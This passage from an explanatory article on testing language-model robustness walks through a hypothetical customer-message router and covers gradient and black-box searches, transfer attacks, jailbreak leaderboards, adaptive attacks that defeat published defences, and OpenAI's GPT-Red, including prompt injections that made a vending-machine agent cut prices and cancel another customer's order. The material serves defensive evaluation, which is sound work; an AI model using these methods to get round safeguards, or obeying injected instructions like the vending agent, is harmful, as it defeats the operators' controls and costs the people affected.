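Without gradients, the search has to find promising edits by trying them. This works reasonably well if the product returns token probabilities, because a drop in the probability of "billing" shows that an edit helps even if the answer doesn't change. But some products return probabilities for only a few tokens, and others return only text. The search then gets no signal until the router makes a mistake.

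If the router picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the tester can estimate those probabilities by sending the same message many times. Suppose an edit raises the chance that the router picks a wrong department from 5% to 10%. A tester who can read the probabilities needs two queries to see the difference, but one who sees only department names has to send each version about 210 times before the expected difference is as large as its 95% margin of error.

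Rate limits slow the search. At 60 messages a minute, a GCG-sized budget of 256,000 evaluations would take about three days for a single message. The operator may also block an account that sends hundreds of near-identical messages. If the test program counts the resulting errors as correct behaviour, each blocked request will make the router look more robust, so the program should record blocked requests separately.

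The tester usually can't read the system prompt. Removing the system prompt greatly changed the results of Beyer and colleagues' GCG tests, so a public copy of the same model with a guessed system prompt may behave quite differently from the deployed system.

Because outputs can vary randomly, an edited message can fail for reasons unrelated to the edit. The tester should resend any version that seems to fail, and send the unedited message the same number of times for comparison.

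A product's name may not identify a fixed model. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Daybreak Red* lists a model name ending in "latest" that is an alias for a separately named version. A log that records only the alias won't show which version answered. When the operator offers no fixed version, the tester can send the same unedited control messages at the start and end of each session. If several answers change, the product has probably changed too, although an update can easily leave them all the same.

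### The model and the system around it

Suppose the router corrects spelling, cuts each message to 300 characters, passes it to the model, and sends uncertain cases to staff. Correcting spelling can make the whole system more robust than the model alone, but cutting messages can make it less robust. If a customer describes a holiday before mentioning an invoice, the router may cut off the part about the invoice.

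Suppose also that a search on the model alone finds damaging edits for 30 of 100 messages, and 12 of those edits still work when the tester sends them through the full product. The product's failure rate may be higher than 12%, because a search on the product itself might find edits that survive the spelling correction and would also find the failures that cutting causes. The difference can be large, as Chen, Wei and colleagues found when their search ignored the system's filter.

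The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide to red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) has separate steps for individual prompts and for the entire system. A report on the router should likewise state whether it covers individual prompts or the entire system, and whether a message sent to a member of staff counts as a success, a failure or neither.

Settings are part of the system too. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes safety tests of 15 closed models, using both single prompts and conversations in which the attacker adapts to the replies. In the conversations, attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time with its reasoning mode off, and roughly half as often with it on. A result for this model therefore means little unless the reasoning setting is reported with it.

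The two kinds of test also ranked the models differently. According to Cisco, which sells AI security products, the attack success rate rose from 2.74% with single prompts to 24.68% in conversations for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. For Amazon's Nova Lite, it fell by 34.74 percentage points. An attacker who may send several messages can also stop after one, so allowing conversations can't make a model safer in the worst case. The fall shows that the conversation test left out single prompts that worked.

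### Four ways to get a result

| Route | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search on the target's own weights | The model under the strongest available searches | Effects of filters and other parts of the product |
| Transfer from a surrogate | Whether edits that break another model also break this one | Failures specific to the target |
| Search through the interface | The whole product, in its current configuration | Failures that take more queries than the limits allow |
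| Replay of a fixed prompt set | How the product handles known cases | Failures that need new edits |

Usually only the developer of a closed model can use its weights to search for prompts. The developer can then run those prompts through the full product, which combines a strong search with a realistic final test. An outside tester can do something similar by running the search on a surrogate model.

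### Why failed transfer proves little

To test the router by transfer, the phone company could give a small open model the same list of departments, use GCG to find strings that make the small model misroute messages, and send those strings to the router. The search runs on the company's own computers, so the router receives only a few queries per message.

In their safety test, Ehghaghi and colleagues treated Qwen3-8B, an open model, as closed and attacked it with strings produced by running up to ten GCG steps on a surrogate model. The attack success rate was 15% on HarmBench and 6% on JailbreakBench.

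The paper names the surrogate as Tulu3-8B-DPO in its description of the experiment, but as Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results, table captions and figures. The reported compute suggests the surrogate was the smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Dividing the final success rate by the reported efficiency gives roughly the compute per request. For searches run directly on the target, this is about 39 TFLOPs for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 520 for Tulu3-8B-DPO. For the transfer test, it is about 31 TFLOPs.

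The interpretation of the 15% depends on which surrogate was used. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-8B come from the same developer and may share training data and methods, whereas Tulu 3 builds on a Llama model from another company. If the surrogate was Qwen2.5-0.5B, the result provides little evidence about transfer between developers.

The result also gives little reason to think that Qwen3-8B resists the other 85% of requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues report no direct search on it. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same series, direct searches had success rates of 36% with GCG and 98% with PAIR. The transfer test can't show whether Qwen3-8B is more robust than that.

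The strings may have been weak, because Qwen2.5-0.5B is easy to break and the search normally stops at its first success, so many strings would have had only a few token changes. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that transfer success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, and they conclude that more compute wouldn't help. But if most searches had already stopped, the later steps produced few new strings to test. Continuing each search after its first success, or looking for strings that work on several surrogates at once, would be a better test of the limit on transfer success.

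A successful transfer is much stronger evidence, because the target really did fail.

### Searching through the interface

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, compared four closed models in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). On each model, it tried 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques for getting round safeguards. A combination counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on over three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five subject areas.

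| Model | From random combinations | From expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

If each combination counts at most once, 6.3% of the random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. A tester without that expertise could have used the same number of queries and concluded that Grok was far more robust.

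The two zeros are strong evidence that the models differ under this search. By the 3/n rule, finding no universal combination among 1,000 random ones puts a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of combinations that are universal. A model with a zero may still have failed on some requests, because a combination that worked on 70% of requests wouldn't count as universal.

The average cost of finding a universal jailbreak could be lower than the reported "over $14,200". If every dollar spent has the same chance of finding one, spending $14,200 without success is consistent with an average cost as low as about $4,700. A better search could also reduce the cost. The gap between the models would still be large.

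### GPT-Red, a model trained to search

A developer can also train a model to do the searching. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes one that the company uses internally to test and train its other models. Much like PAIR, it sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, but it has been trained extensively for the task.

Most of GPT-Red's training concerned prompt injections, which are texts placed in, for example, an email or web page to make a model follow someone else's instructions. Each training scenario specifies which text GPT-Red may control and what counts as a failure. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defending models earn one for resisting while still completing their original task. Both sides train at the same time, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks as the defenders improve. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

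These are the main results that OpenAI reports:

- GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of new scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.
- GPT-5.6 Sol had one sixth as many failures on OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections as its best production model from four months earlier.
- GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.
- General capabilities stayed the same, and the model didn't start refusing more legitimate requests.

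All of these figures come from OpenAI's own tests, which outsiders can't repeat because GPT-Red isn't public. The comparison with human testers doesn't separate the effect of better attacks from the effect of more attempts. GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a low failure rate against GPT-Red is weaker evidence that the model resists attacks from other sources. OpenAI used held-out scenarios to test whether the improvement carries over to new situations, but the attacker was still GPT-Red.

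OpenAI calculates GPT-Red's success rates as averages over all attempts, so the 0.05% doesn't show how many scenarios are vulnerable. The same average could come from a tiny success rate in every scenario or a larger one in a few.

Some developers avoid this problem in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models, by giving the share of scenarios that fail within different numbers of attempts. Readers can then see how much that share rises with more attempts. The router's supplier could likewise report the share of messages misrouted at least once within one, ten and 100 rewordings.

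OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red first developed its attacks on a simulated copy, where it could see which actions the agent took. It then used them on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. Using the copy kept most of the trial and error off the live system. It also meant that GPT-Red had a description of the system and more feedback than an ordinary customer would, so the result doesn't show how hard the attack would be for an outsider.

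### Replaying fixed prompts

Replaying a saved set of prompts takes few queries and makes it easy to compare versions of a system. Garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, works mostly this way. Each of its probes sends prompts that test for one kind of weakness, and a detector checks the replies. A few probes generate new prompts based on the model's answers, so a report should list the probes used and the version of Garak.

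A fixed set of prompts becomes less useful once developers have seen it. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a safety benchmark of over 1,010 expert-written prompts, keeps about half of them private so that models can't train on them. It also pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one, which shows whether a model has become safer or just refuses more often. The router needs a similar check, because a version that sends everything to a member of staff would never choose the wrong department.

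A benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses replay to measure how much a fixed set of attacks lowers a system's safety score. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe the method. The program sends 1,200 prompts from 12 categories of hazard, applies each attack tactic to each prompt, and sends the results to the same system. The resilience gap is

$$\text{gap} = \text{safe rate on the original prompts} - \text{safe rate on the altered prompts}$$

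Across 39 open-weight text systems, the safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack. Every system scored lower, and 35 of them dropped one or two grades on a five-grade scale.

The safe rate under attack is an average over tactics, so it can be far above robust accuracy. With 19 tactics, a system that fails on every prompt under exactly one tactic would have a safe rate of about 95% and a robust accuracy of zero. Adding a tactic that rarely works also shrinks the gap between the safe rates with and without attack. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure risk, because an attacker needs only one success.

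The judge creates a more serious problem. In a check on 921 items with attack prompts, it missed 17.1% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. If those rates held for the 39 systems, the measured 39.9% of unsafe replies under attack would correspond to a true rate of

$$\frac{39.9 - 29.7}{82.9 - 29.7} \approx 19\%$$

The measured rate on the original prompts was 20.1%, below the 29.7% that the judge would wrongly flag even if every reply were safe. The judge's false-positive rate must therefore be lower on replies to these prompts. Some of the resilience gap may come from the judge making more mistakes on replies to attack prompts. This calculation doesn't show how much of the gap is real, because the 921 items may not represent the systems' actual replies.

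The benchmark is also an early version that covers single messages in English. The published results don't name the systems tested, so buyers can't use the results to choose a product. MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026, but in June it still described version 0.5 as a draft on its website.

### A test plan for the router

Published guides to testing AI products cover much more than perturbation search. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026), from OWASP, a nonprofit that writes security guidance, has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The phone company needs the planning, reproducible findings and follow-up that the manual recommends, but it doesn't need to find out whether an intruder could keep control of its router.

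Suppose the router returns only the name of a department, and the supplier allows 20 messages a minute. The company could run the test like this:

1. Get authorisation. The supplier agrees in writing to the dates, the number of messages and the way to report problems. The company removes customers' personal details.
2. Freeze the version. The supplier keeps one version and its settings unchanged for three days. The company sends 20 control messages at the start and end of each day in case something changes anyway.
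3. Write down the claim: "The router still picks the right department when customers reword their messages." A version of a message fails if the router gets it wrong at least six times in ten.
4. Choose the allowed edits. A separate language model writes paraphrases and replaces words with synonyms. A program adds typos at the rate found in real messages.
5. Run a pilot. The company tries 60 rewordings of each of 50 messages to find problems with the program and see when new failures become rare.
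6. Set the budget. The pilot finds few new failures after the first 25 rewordings, so the company sets a limit of 30 per message.
7. Use held-out items. The main test uses 200 other messages, chosen at random from customer records. Two employees have agreed on the right department for each.
8. Check the failures by hand. Reviewers read each damaging reworded message without seeing the router's answer and decide where it should go.
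9. Retest after every update.

The authorisation should cover security problems as well as misrouted messages. Goel and colleagues recommend coordinated disclosure, in which the tester tells the operator privately and typically waits 30, 60 or 90 days before publishing. Outside testers may struggle to find someone to report a problem to. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an article co-written by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers have concrete routes for reporting ways round their safeguards.

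In the main test, the company first sends each of the 200 unedited messages ten times. The router fails on eight messages. For the other 192, the program sends one reworded message at a time. Whenever the router picks a wrong department, the program sends that version ten more times and counts only those ten. If the router picks a wrong department in at least six of them, the search stops for that message. Otherwise, it continues.

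The search finds failures for 46 messages. Reviewers reject seven of them because the new wording changes what the customer wants. The program continues searching on those seven and finds acceptable failures for two, bringing the final count to 41. Reviewing every possible rewording, instead of only the failures, would mean reading about 6,000 messages.

These are the query counts for the test, which are invented, like all its results:

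| Part of the test | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 50 × 60 | 3,000 |
| Unedited messages | 200 × 10 | 2,000 |
| Searches that find no failure | 146 × 30 | 4,380 |
| Searches that find a failure | 46 × 11 on average | 506 |
| Repeats after a wrong answer | 70 × 10 | 700 |
| Continued searches after the human check | 110 + 3 × 10 | 140 |
| Control messages | 20 × 2 × 3 | 120 |
| Total | | 10,846 |

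At 20 messages a minute, this takes about nine hours. The company can report that the router handles 96% of the unedited messages correctly, but only 75.5% when the search may try up to 30 rewordings of each. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from about 70% to 81%, and a longer search could lower the figure. The search may also have tried some damaging rewordings without detecting them, because a rewording that the router gets wrong 60% of the time still has a 40% chance of getting a correct answer on the first try.

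The company should also say how serious the failures are. A delayed cancellation could cost a customer another month's fee, while a misrouted question about opening hours wastes a few minutes. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft system for rating safeguard failures from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The system scores each failure from zero to three on how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

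A month later, the supplier updates the router and says it has fixed the problem. The company replays the 41 damaging rewordings, and only six still fail. It then runs the search again on the same 200 messages, with new rewordings and the same limit. The new version fails on the same eight unedited messages, and the search finds acceptable rewordings that cause failures on 37 others.

In total, 49 messages failed before the update and 45 fail after it. Nineteen failed only before and 15 fail only after, so the paired 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −4 to 8 percentage points. The supplier has fixed most of the wordings that the company reported, but there's no clear evidence that the router handles rewording any better. For the next update, the company should draw a new set of messages, in case the supplier has trained the router on the old ones.

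## What a success rate shows about robustness

Suppose the supplier tests the router's next version with GCG and finds damaging strings for only four of 100 messages. It has to test the search itself before it can attribute the low success rate to the router's robustness.

### Explanations for a low rate

Each explanation has its own check, which changes a single part of the search. Only the budget check scores more candidates. These results are invented.

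| Possible explanation | Check | Messages with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (original search) | None | 4 |
| The budget was too small | Score ten times as many candidates, over several restarts | 6 |
| The objective was poor | Score candidates by how far "sales" is ahead of "billing" | 5 |
| The gradient was misleading | Draw swaps at random from the whole vocabulary | 31 |
| The search space left out the weak spot | Put the string before the message instead of after it | 7 |
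| The defence was tuned to the known search | Redesign the search around the router's spelling corrector | 6 |

The gradient was the main problem, since the same number of random swaps found failures for 27 more messages. But the other four checks still used that gradient, so their small increases don't rule out the other explanations. The supplier should repeat those checks with random swaps.

Unlike a failure in the other checks, a failure in the search-space check may leave the supplier's original claim true but too narrow. The router may still resist strings placed after the message even if strings placed before it cause failures.

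### Obfuscated gradients

Researchers working on image classifiers encountered misleading gradients years before GCG existed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand searches with full access to the model, but seven seemed robust because they had gradients that no search could use, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients.

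A gradient can become useless in several ways. Some defences include a step with no usable derivative, as the router's spelling corrector does. Others add randomness, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. A very long chain of computations can also make the gradient vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues replaced the bad gradients with better estimates, for instance by averaging over many random draws. Under the original papers' limits on image changes, accuracy fell to 9% or lower for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the seventh.

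The two remaining defences trained the classifier on images that a search had found. One of them kept an accuracy of 47%, and its developers had already run every check that Athalye and colleagues recommend. These are the warning signs that the checks look for:

- A search that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- A search without gradients does better than one with them.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient search missed.
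- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.
- Allowing unlimited changes doesn't raise it to 100%.

The last sign is easy to test on the router. If the search is allowed to replace every word of an invoice message, it can turn the message into an ordinary sales enquiry, which the router sends to sales. If it still finds no text that the router sends to sales, the search is flawed.

The signs that compare searches with and without gradients need more careful interpretation for text. The gradient is only a rough guide there, so random swaps may beat a gradient-based search even on a model with no defence. Running both searches on an undefended copy of the model shows how much of the difference comes from the defence.

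A search can also fail despite passing all five checks. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had come to treat the list as sufficient, although it doesn't cover every case. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, instead examine the search itself. They propose six indicators that can be computed automatically to detect when the optimisation has gone wrong, with a fix for each kind of failure.

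### Retesting with the defence in view

A search is adaptive if the tester redesigns it for the particular defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that non-adaptive searches give a useful baseline but miss what a determined attacker would do after learning how the defence works.

Chen, Wei and colleagues compared two ways of testing defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured robustness as the share of 50 harmful requests that the model still refused. They first searched for strings on an undefended copy of the model and sent them to the defended versions. They then ran the search on each complete defended system.

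| Defence | Search ignores the defence | Search includes the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Filter for improbable text | 100% | 0% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 98% | 0% |
| Random masking of tokens | 100% | 80% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 100% | 82% |

The filter's 100% score showed only that it stops strings that weren't designed to evade it. A tester might reasonably have taken the score as strong evidence that the filter works, because the same strings worked every time on the undefended model.

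Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adaptive searches broke 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

An adaptive search can still be a poor one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses an image defence against which an adaptive search did about as well as one that ignored the defence. The paper treats this as a warning sign, because knowing about a defence should almost always help. The adaptive search had averaged several perturbations, each produced by a search that didn't work.

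The 80% and 82% for the randomised defences are therefore hard to interpret. The randomness may protect the model, or it may only obstruct the search.

### Explanations for a high rate

A high rate proves that the search found something, but the failures may have little to do with the claim. Suppose a different search finds failures for 90 of 100 messages. The company sorts the messages by the mildest edit that works:

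| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| No failure | 10 |
| The only "failures" change the right department | 8 |
| Fails only with a string of unrelated tokens | 52 |
| Fails with wording a customer might use, after more than 1,000 tries | 18 |
| Fails with wording a customer might use, within 30 tries | 12 |

The eight messages whose correct department changed shouldn't count as failures. Excluding them gives a failure rate of 82%, which is the right figure for a claim about people who want the router to fail and can run a search. For a claim about customers rewording their messages, the right figure is 30%. A search limited to 30 tries would have given 12%.

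To sort messages this way, the company has to search each kind of edit separately. A search that allows every kind at once and stops at the model's first failure will often stop at a token string, even when a synonym would also have made the model fail.

An overall rate also doesn't show differences between subjects. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that breaking a single model took up to about five times as much compute for some categories of harm as for others. The router could likewise withstand most searches on billing messages but fail easily on cancellations.

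### Worst cases and ordinary use

Rare failures matter in ordinary use mainly because of scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If the router has a one in 100,000 chance of mishandling each message, a test of 1,000 messages has a 1% chance of showing a failure. Over a million messages, at least one failure is almost certain, and the company should expect about ten.

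In practice, the chance of failure varies between messages. If message i fails with probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure in n messages is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

A few messages with unusually high probabilities often account for much of this risk, and a small test may include none of them. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the highest probabilities from a smaller sample:

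1. They estimate the failure probability p of each test query, from repeated responses or from the model's own token probabilities.
2. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. They extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in deployment.

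Suppose the score is −1.9 for the top 1% of the router's messages and −1.5 for the top 0.1%, which correspond to failure probabilities of 0.12% and 1.1%. Each tenfold step in rarity adds 0.4 to the score, so the forecast score for the top 0.001% is −0.7, or a failure probability of 13%. From a sample of 1,000 messages, we would predict that the most fragile message in 100,000 fails about one time in eight.

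Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for harmful information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts for the single most failure-prone query were off by a factor of about 50 on average, and about a third were too low. The method can give useful warning of a risk that testing hasn't yet revealed, but its forecasts are too rough to guarantee safety.

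The argument from scale applies only to inputs that people might send without searching for them. The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that nobody adapts their queries to the model. A million customers will send many oddly phrased prompts, but they won't send a particular string of twenty unrelated tokens unless someone finds it by searching and shares it.

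Even for plausible wording, a search result says little about how often customers will meet a failure. In the company's earlier test, the search found damaging rewordings for 41 of 200 messages within 30 tries. If each of those messages has exactly one damaging version among 30 equally common ones, the chance of misrouting a random rewording is

$$\frac{41}{200 \times 30} \approx 0.7\%$$

If all 30 versions of each were damaging, the chance would be 20.5%. The search can't distinguish these cases because it stops at the first failure. The company needs a random sample of real messages to measure how often the router fails in ordinary use.

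### How smoothing gives a lower bound

A certificate can provide a lower bound on robust accuracy, which a search can't. Large language models are too complex for most methods of proof, but randomised smoothing needs only the model's outputs. *CluCERT* (2025) describes a version for text that makes many copies of the input, masks random words in each, replaces them with similar ones, and takes the classifier's most common answer.

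The proof is easiest to follow with simple masking. Each token of the message is hidden with probability β, independently of the others. The router picks a department for each of many masked copies and returns the majority choice. Let p_A be the share of copies for which it picks the right department.

Now suppose someone replaces d tokens. With probability β^d, the mask hides all of them, and a copy of the edited message is then identical to a copy of the original. The router must give the same answer to both. In the worst case, its mistakes on the original all fall on those copies, and it gets every other copy of the edited message wrong. The share of right answers for the edited message is therefore at least

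$$p_{\text{adv}} \ge p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$$

With β = 0.8 and p_A = 90%, the bound is 70% for one replaced token, 54% for two and 41% for three. Replacing any two tokens cannot change the majority vote, but replacing three might.

Heavy masking with β = 0.8 leaves the router only about four words of a twenty-word message, so it may misroute many unedited messages. But with β = 0.5, the bound can't exceed 50% if even one token is replaced, which isn't enough to guarantee a majority.

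The proof depends on several conditions:

- The company must deploy the voting router. The certificate doesn't apply to the original router, and if the product answers from a single masked copy, a bound of 54% allows it to be wrong 46% of the time.
- The edit must replace tokens one for one. An added word shifts the rest of the message, so this proof doesn't cover it.
- The tester has to estimate p_A from a sample of copies and use the lower end of a confidence interval, so the certificate holds only with the stated confidence.
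- The right answer must stay the same after every covered edit.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) randomly delete tokens instead of masking them, which lets them certify a classifier against insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. They delete a larger share of the tokens in longer texts, which can usually lose more words without changing the classifier's answer. They report gains of up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods in the median number of texts a certificate covers. For a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000, that amounts to roughly five more edits, because each further substitution multiplies the number of possible texts by millions.

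### Both bounds on one set of messages

Suppose the company tests the voting router on 100 messages and allows any replacement of up to two tokens that leaves the correct department unchanged. With β = 0.8, a certificate requires a p_A above 86%, because p_A must stay above 50% after subtracting 1 − 0.8² = 36%. The company calculates a lower confidence limit on p_A for each message, then runs an adaptive search on the same router with the same allowed edits. The results are invented.

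| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any edit | 8 |
| Right at first, but the search finds a failure | 21 |
| No failure found, but no certificate | 16 |
| Certified | 55 |

Robust accuracy is at least 55%, based on the certificates, and at most 71%, because the search and the unedited test found failures for 29 messages. The gap consists of the 16 undecided messages. A stronger search might find failures for some of them, and a better certificate might cover others. If the search ever finds a failure on a certified message, the company should look for a bug, since a wrong confidence limit would be rare.

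The confidence level has to cover the whole set of limits. With 99.99% confidence for each message, all 100 limits hold together with at least 99% confidence. Chen, Wei and colleagues use 99% confidence for each of 50 requests separately. If each limit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong is about 39%.

### The gap in a published test

Chen, Wei and colleagues also report both kinds of bound, but theirs don't combine into a range. The randomly masked version of Llama-3-8B had 80% robustness against their search with up to 20 added tokens. Their certificates are for a safety detector, which only labels requests as harmful or safe, and they give the number of tokens that someone can replace without changing the label. With Llama-3-8B as the detector and random masking, the average was 1.82 tokens when the edits could fall anywhere in the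 request, and 6.57 in a separate test with padding after the request, where the edits could not touch the first ten tokens.

The search's 80% is a share of requests and the certificates' 6.57 is an average number of tokens, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The masking formula shows how far apart the two results are. The detector in this test labels a request harmful if it flags as few as one in 22,000 masked copies, a threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Even a perfect detector can be certified against d replacements only if β^d is above that threshold. With β = 0.25, the limit is seven tokens, so the average of 6.57 is close to the maximum and reflects the settings more than the detector. No request could have a certificate for 20 replaced tokens, so for edits of that size the certificates don't rule out any value below the search's 80%.

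The certificates also depend heavily on the low threshold. When Chen, Wei and colleagues raised it to 10% or 50% in tests with edits anywhere in the request, the average certified number fell to zero. A low threshold makes certificates easier to obtain, but it can make the detector flag more harmless messages. They chose their threshold using a set of harmless prompts, and note that this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false-positive rate.

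They expect the true robustness of the randomised defences to be well below 80%, partly because 20 added tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. But if a detector then changes its label to "safe", the new label is correct, so those cases shouldn't count as failures.

The same problem limits how much a certificate should cover. Chen, Wei and colleagues estimated by hand that an average of 2.12 tokens can change before a request might lose its harmful meaning. Their best token-level certificate averaged 2.02, so a much larger one would have covered edits that change the right answer. For the router, changing just one word can do this. Replacing "invoice" with "broadband" in "Please check my latest invoice" makes it a message for technical support. A certificate that covers every one-word replacement would prove that the router still mistakenly sends it to billing.

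### Edits that favour one model

Success rates can also mislead when they are used to rank models. For example, two searches disagreed about whether safety training had helped Qwen3-4B. A tester can cause a similar reversal by choosing which model to search on. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) used TextAttack to find word substitutions in 285 MMLU questions that made one model answer wrongly, then gave the edited questions to two other models of similar size.

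| Model the search targeted | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original questions) | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 47% | 68% | 64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 69% | 53% |

Each model's score fell most when the search targeted that model. Qwen2-7B leads on the original questions, but Llama-3.1-8B is eight points ahead on the questions edited against Qwen. A robustness benchmark containing only those edited questions would favor Llama, even if every edit were harmless.

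A fairer comparison uses each model's score on the questions edited against it. Mistral scored 47%, Qwen 52% and Llama 53%. With 285 questions, each score has a standard error of about three points, so the one-point difference between Qwen and Llama could be due to chance.

Dubrovsky and colleagues then added a rule that accepts an edit only if the target gets the question wrong and the other two models get it right. When Mistral was the target, its score fell from 59% to 46%, while Qwen stayed at 74% and Llama rose from 69% to 71%. The stable scores suggest that many of the edited questions still had a clear answer, since two models could find it. They don't show that Qwen and Llama are robust, because the rule rejects an edit if either of them gets the question wrong. Some of the other results under this rule come from a small set of chemistry questions, so they aren't comparable with the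 original scores.

The same selection affects a comparison of model sizes. Under the rule, Llama-3.2-11B fell from 69% to 59%, just below the 3B version's 60%. Dubrovsky and colleagues suggest that larger models may be disproportionately sensitive to some edits. But the larger model was the target in all of these tests, so the results can't show whether size made it more fragile.

Paraphrases can have a similar effect. A language model trained to write paraphrases that hurt performance lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 81% to 71%, while the other models' scores fell much less. When the researchers relaxed the requirement to avoid lowering the other models' scores, the paraphrases often lost the original meaning.

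Anyone who publishes a fixed set of edited questions should say which models the edits came from. A buyer comparing two routers should run the same search separately on each.

### What a result justifies

The wording of a claim should match the system, the edits and the budget in the test. These examples use the router:

| Result | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| A search with 30 rewordings finds failures for 4 of 100 messages | "This search found damaging rewordings for 4% of the messages." | "Customers can safely reword the other 96%." |
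| GCG finds damaging strings for 82 of 100 messages | "Someone with the weights can make the router misroute most of these messages." | "The router misroutes 82% of customers' messages." |
| The router resists strings found on an undefended copy | "The defence stops these strings." | "The defence stops people who know how it works." |
| Certificates cover 55 of 100 messages, and 71 have no known failure | "With up to two replaced tokens, robust accuracy on these messages is 55–71%, at the stated confidence." | "At least 55% of messages survive any paraphrase." |
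| Router B scores higher than router A on edits found using A | "These edits do more damage to A." | "B is more robust than A." |
| A random sample of 1,000 customer messages contains no failures | "At 95% confidence, the router misroutes at most about 0.3% of such messages." | "The router won't misroute any of next year's million messages." |
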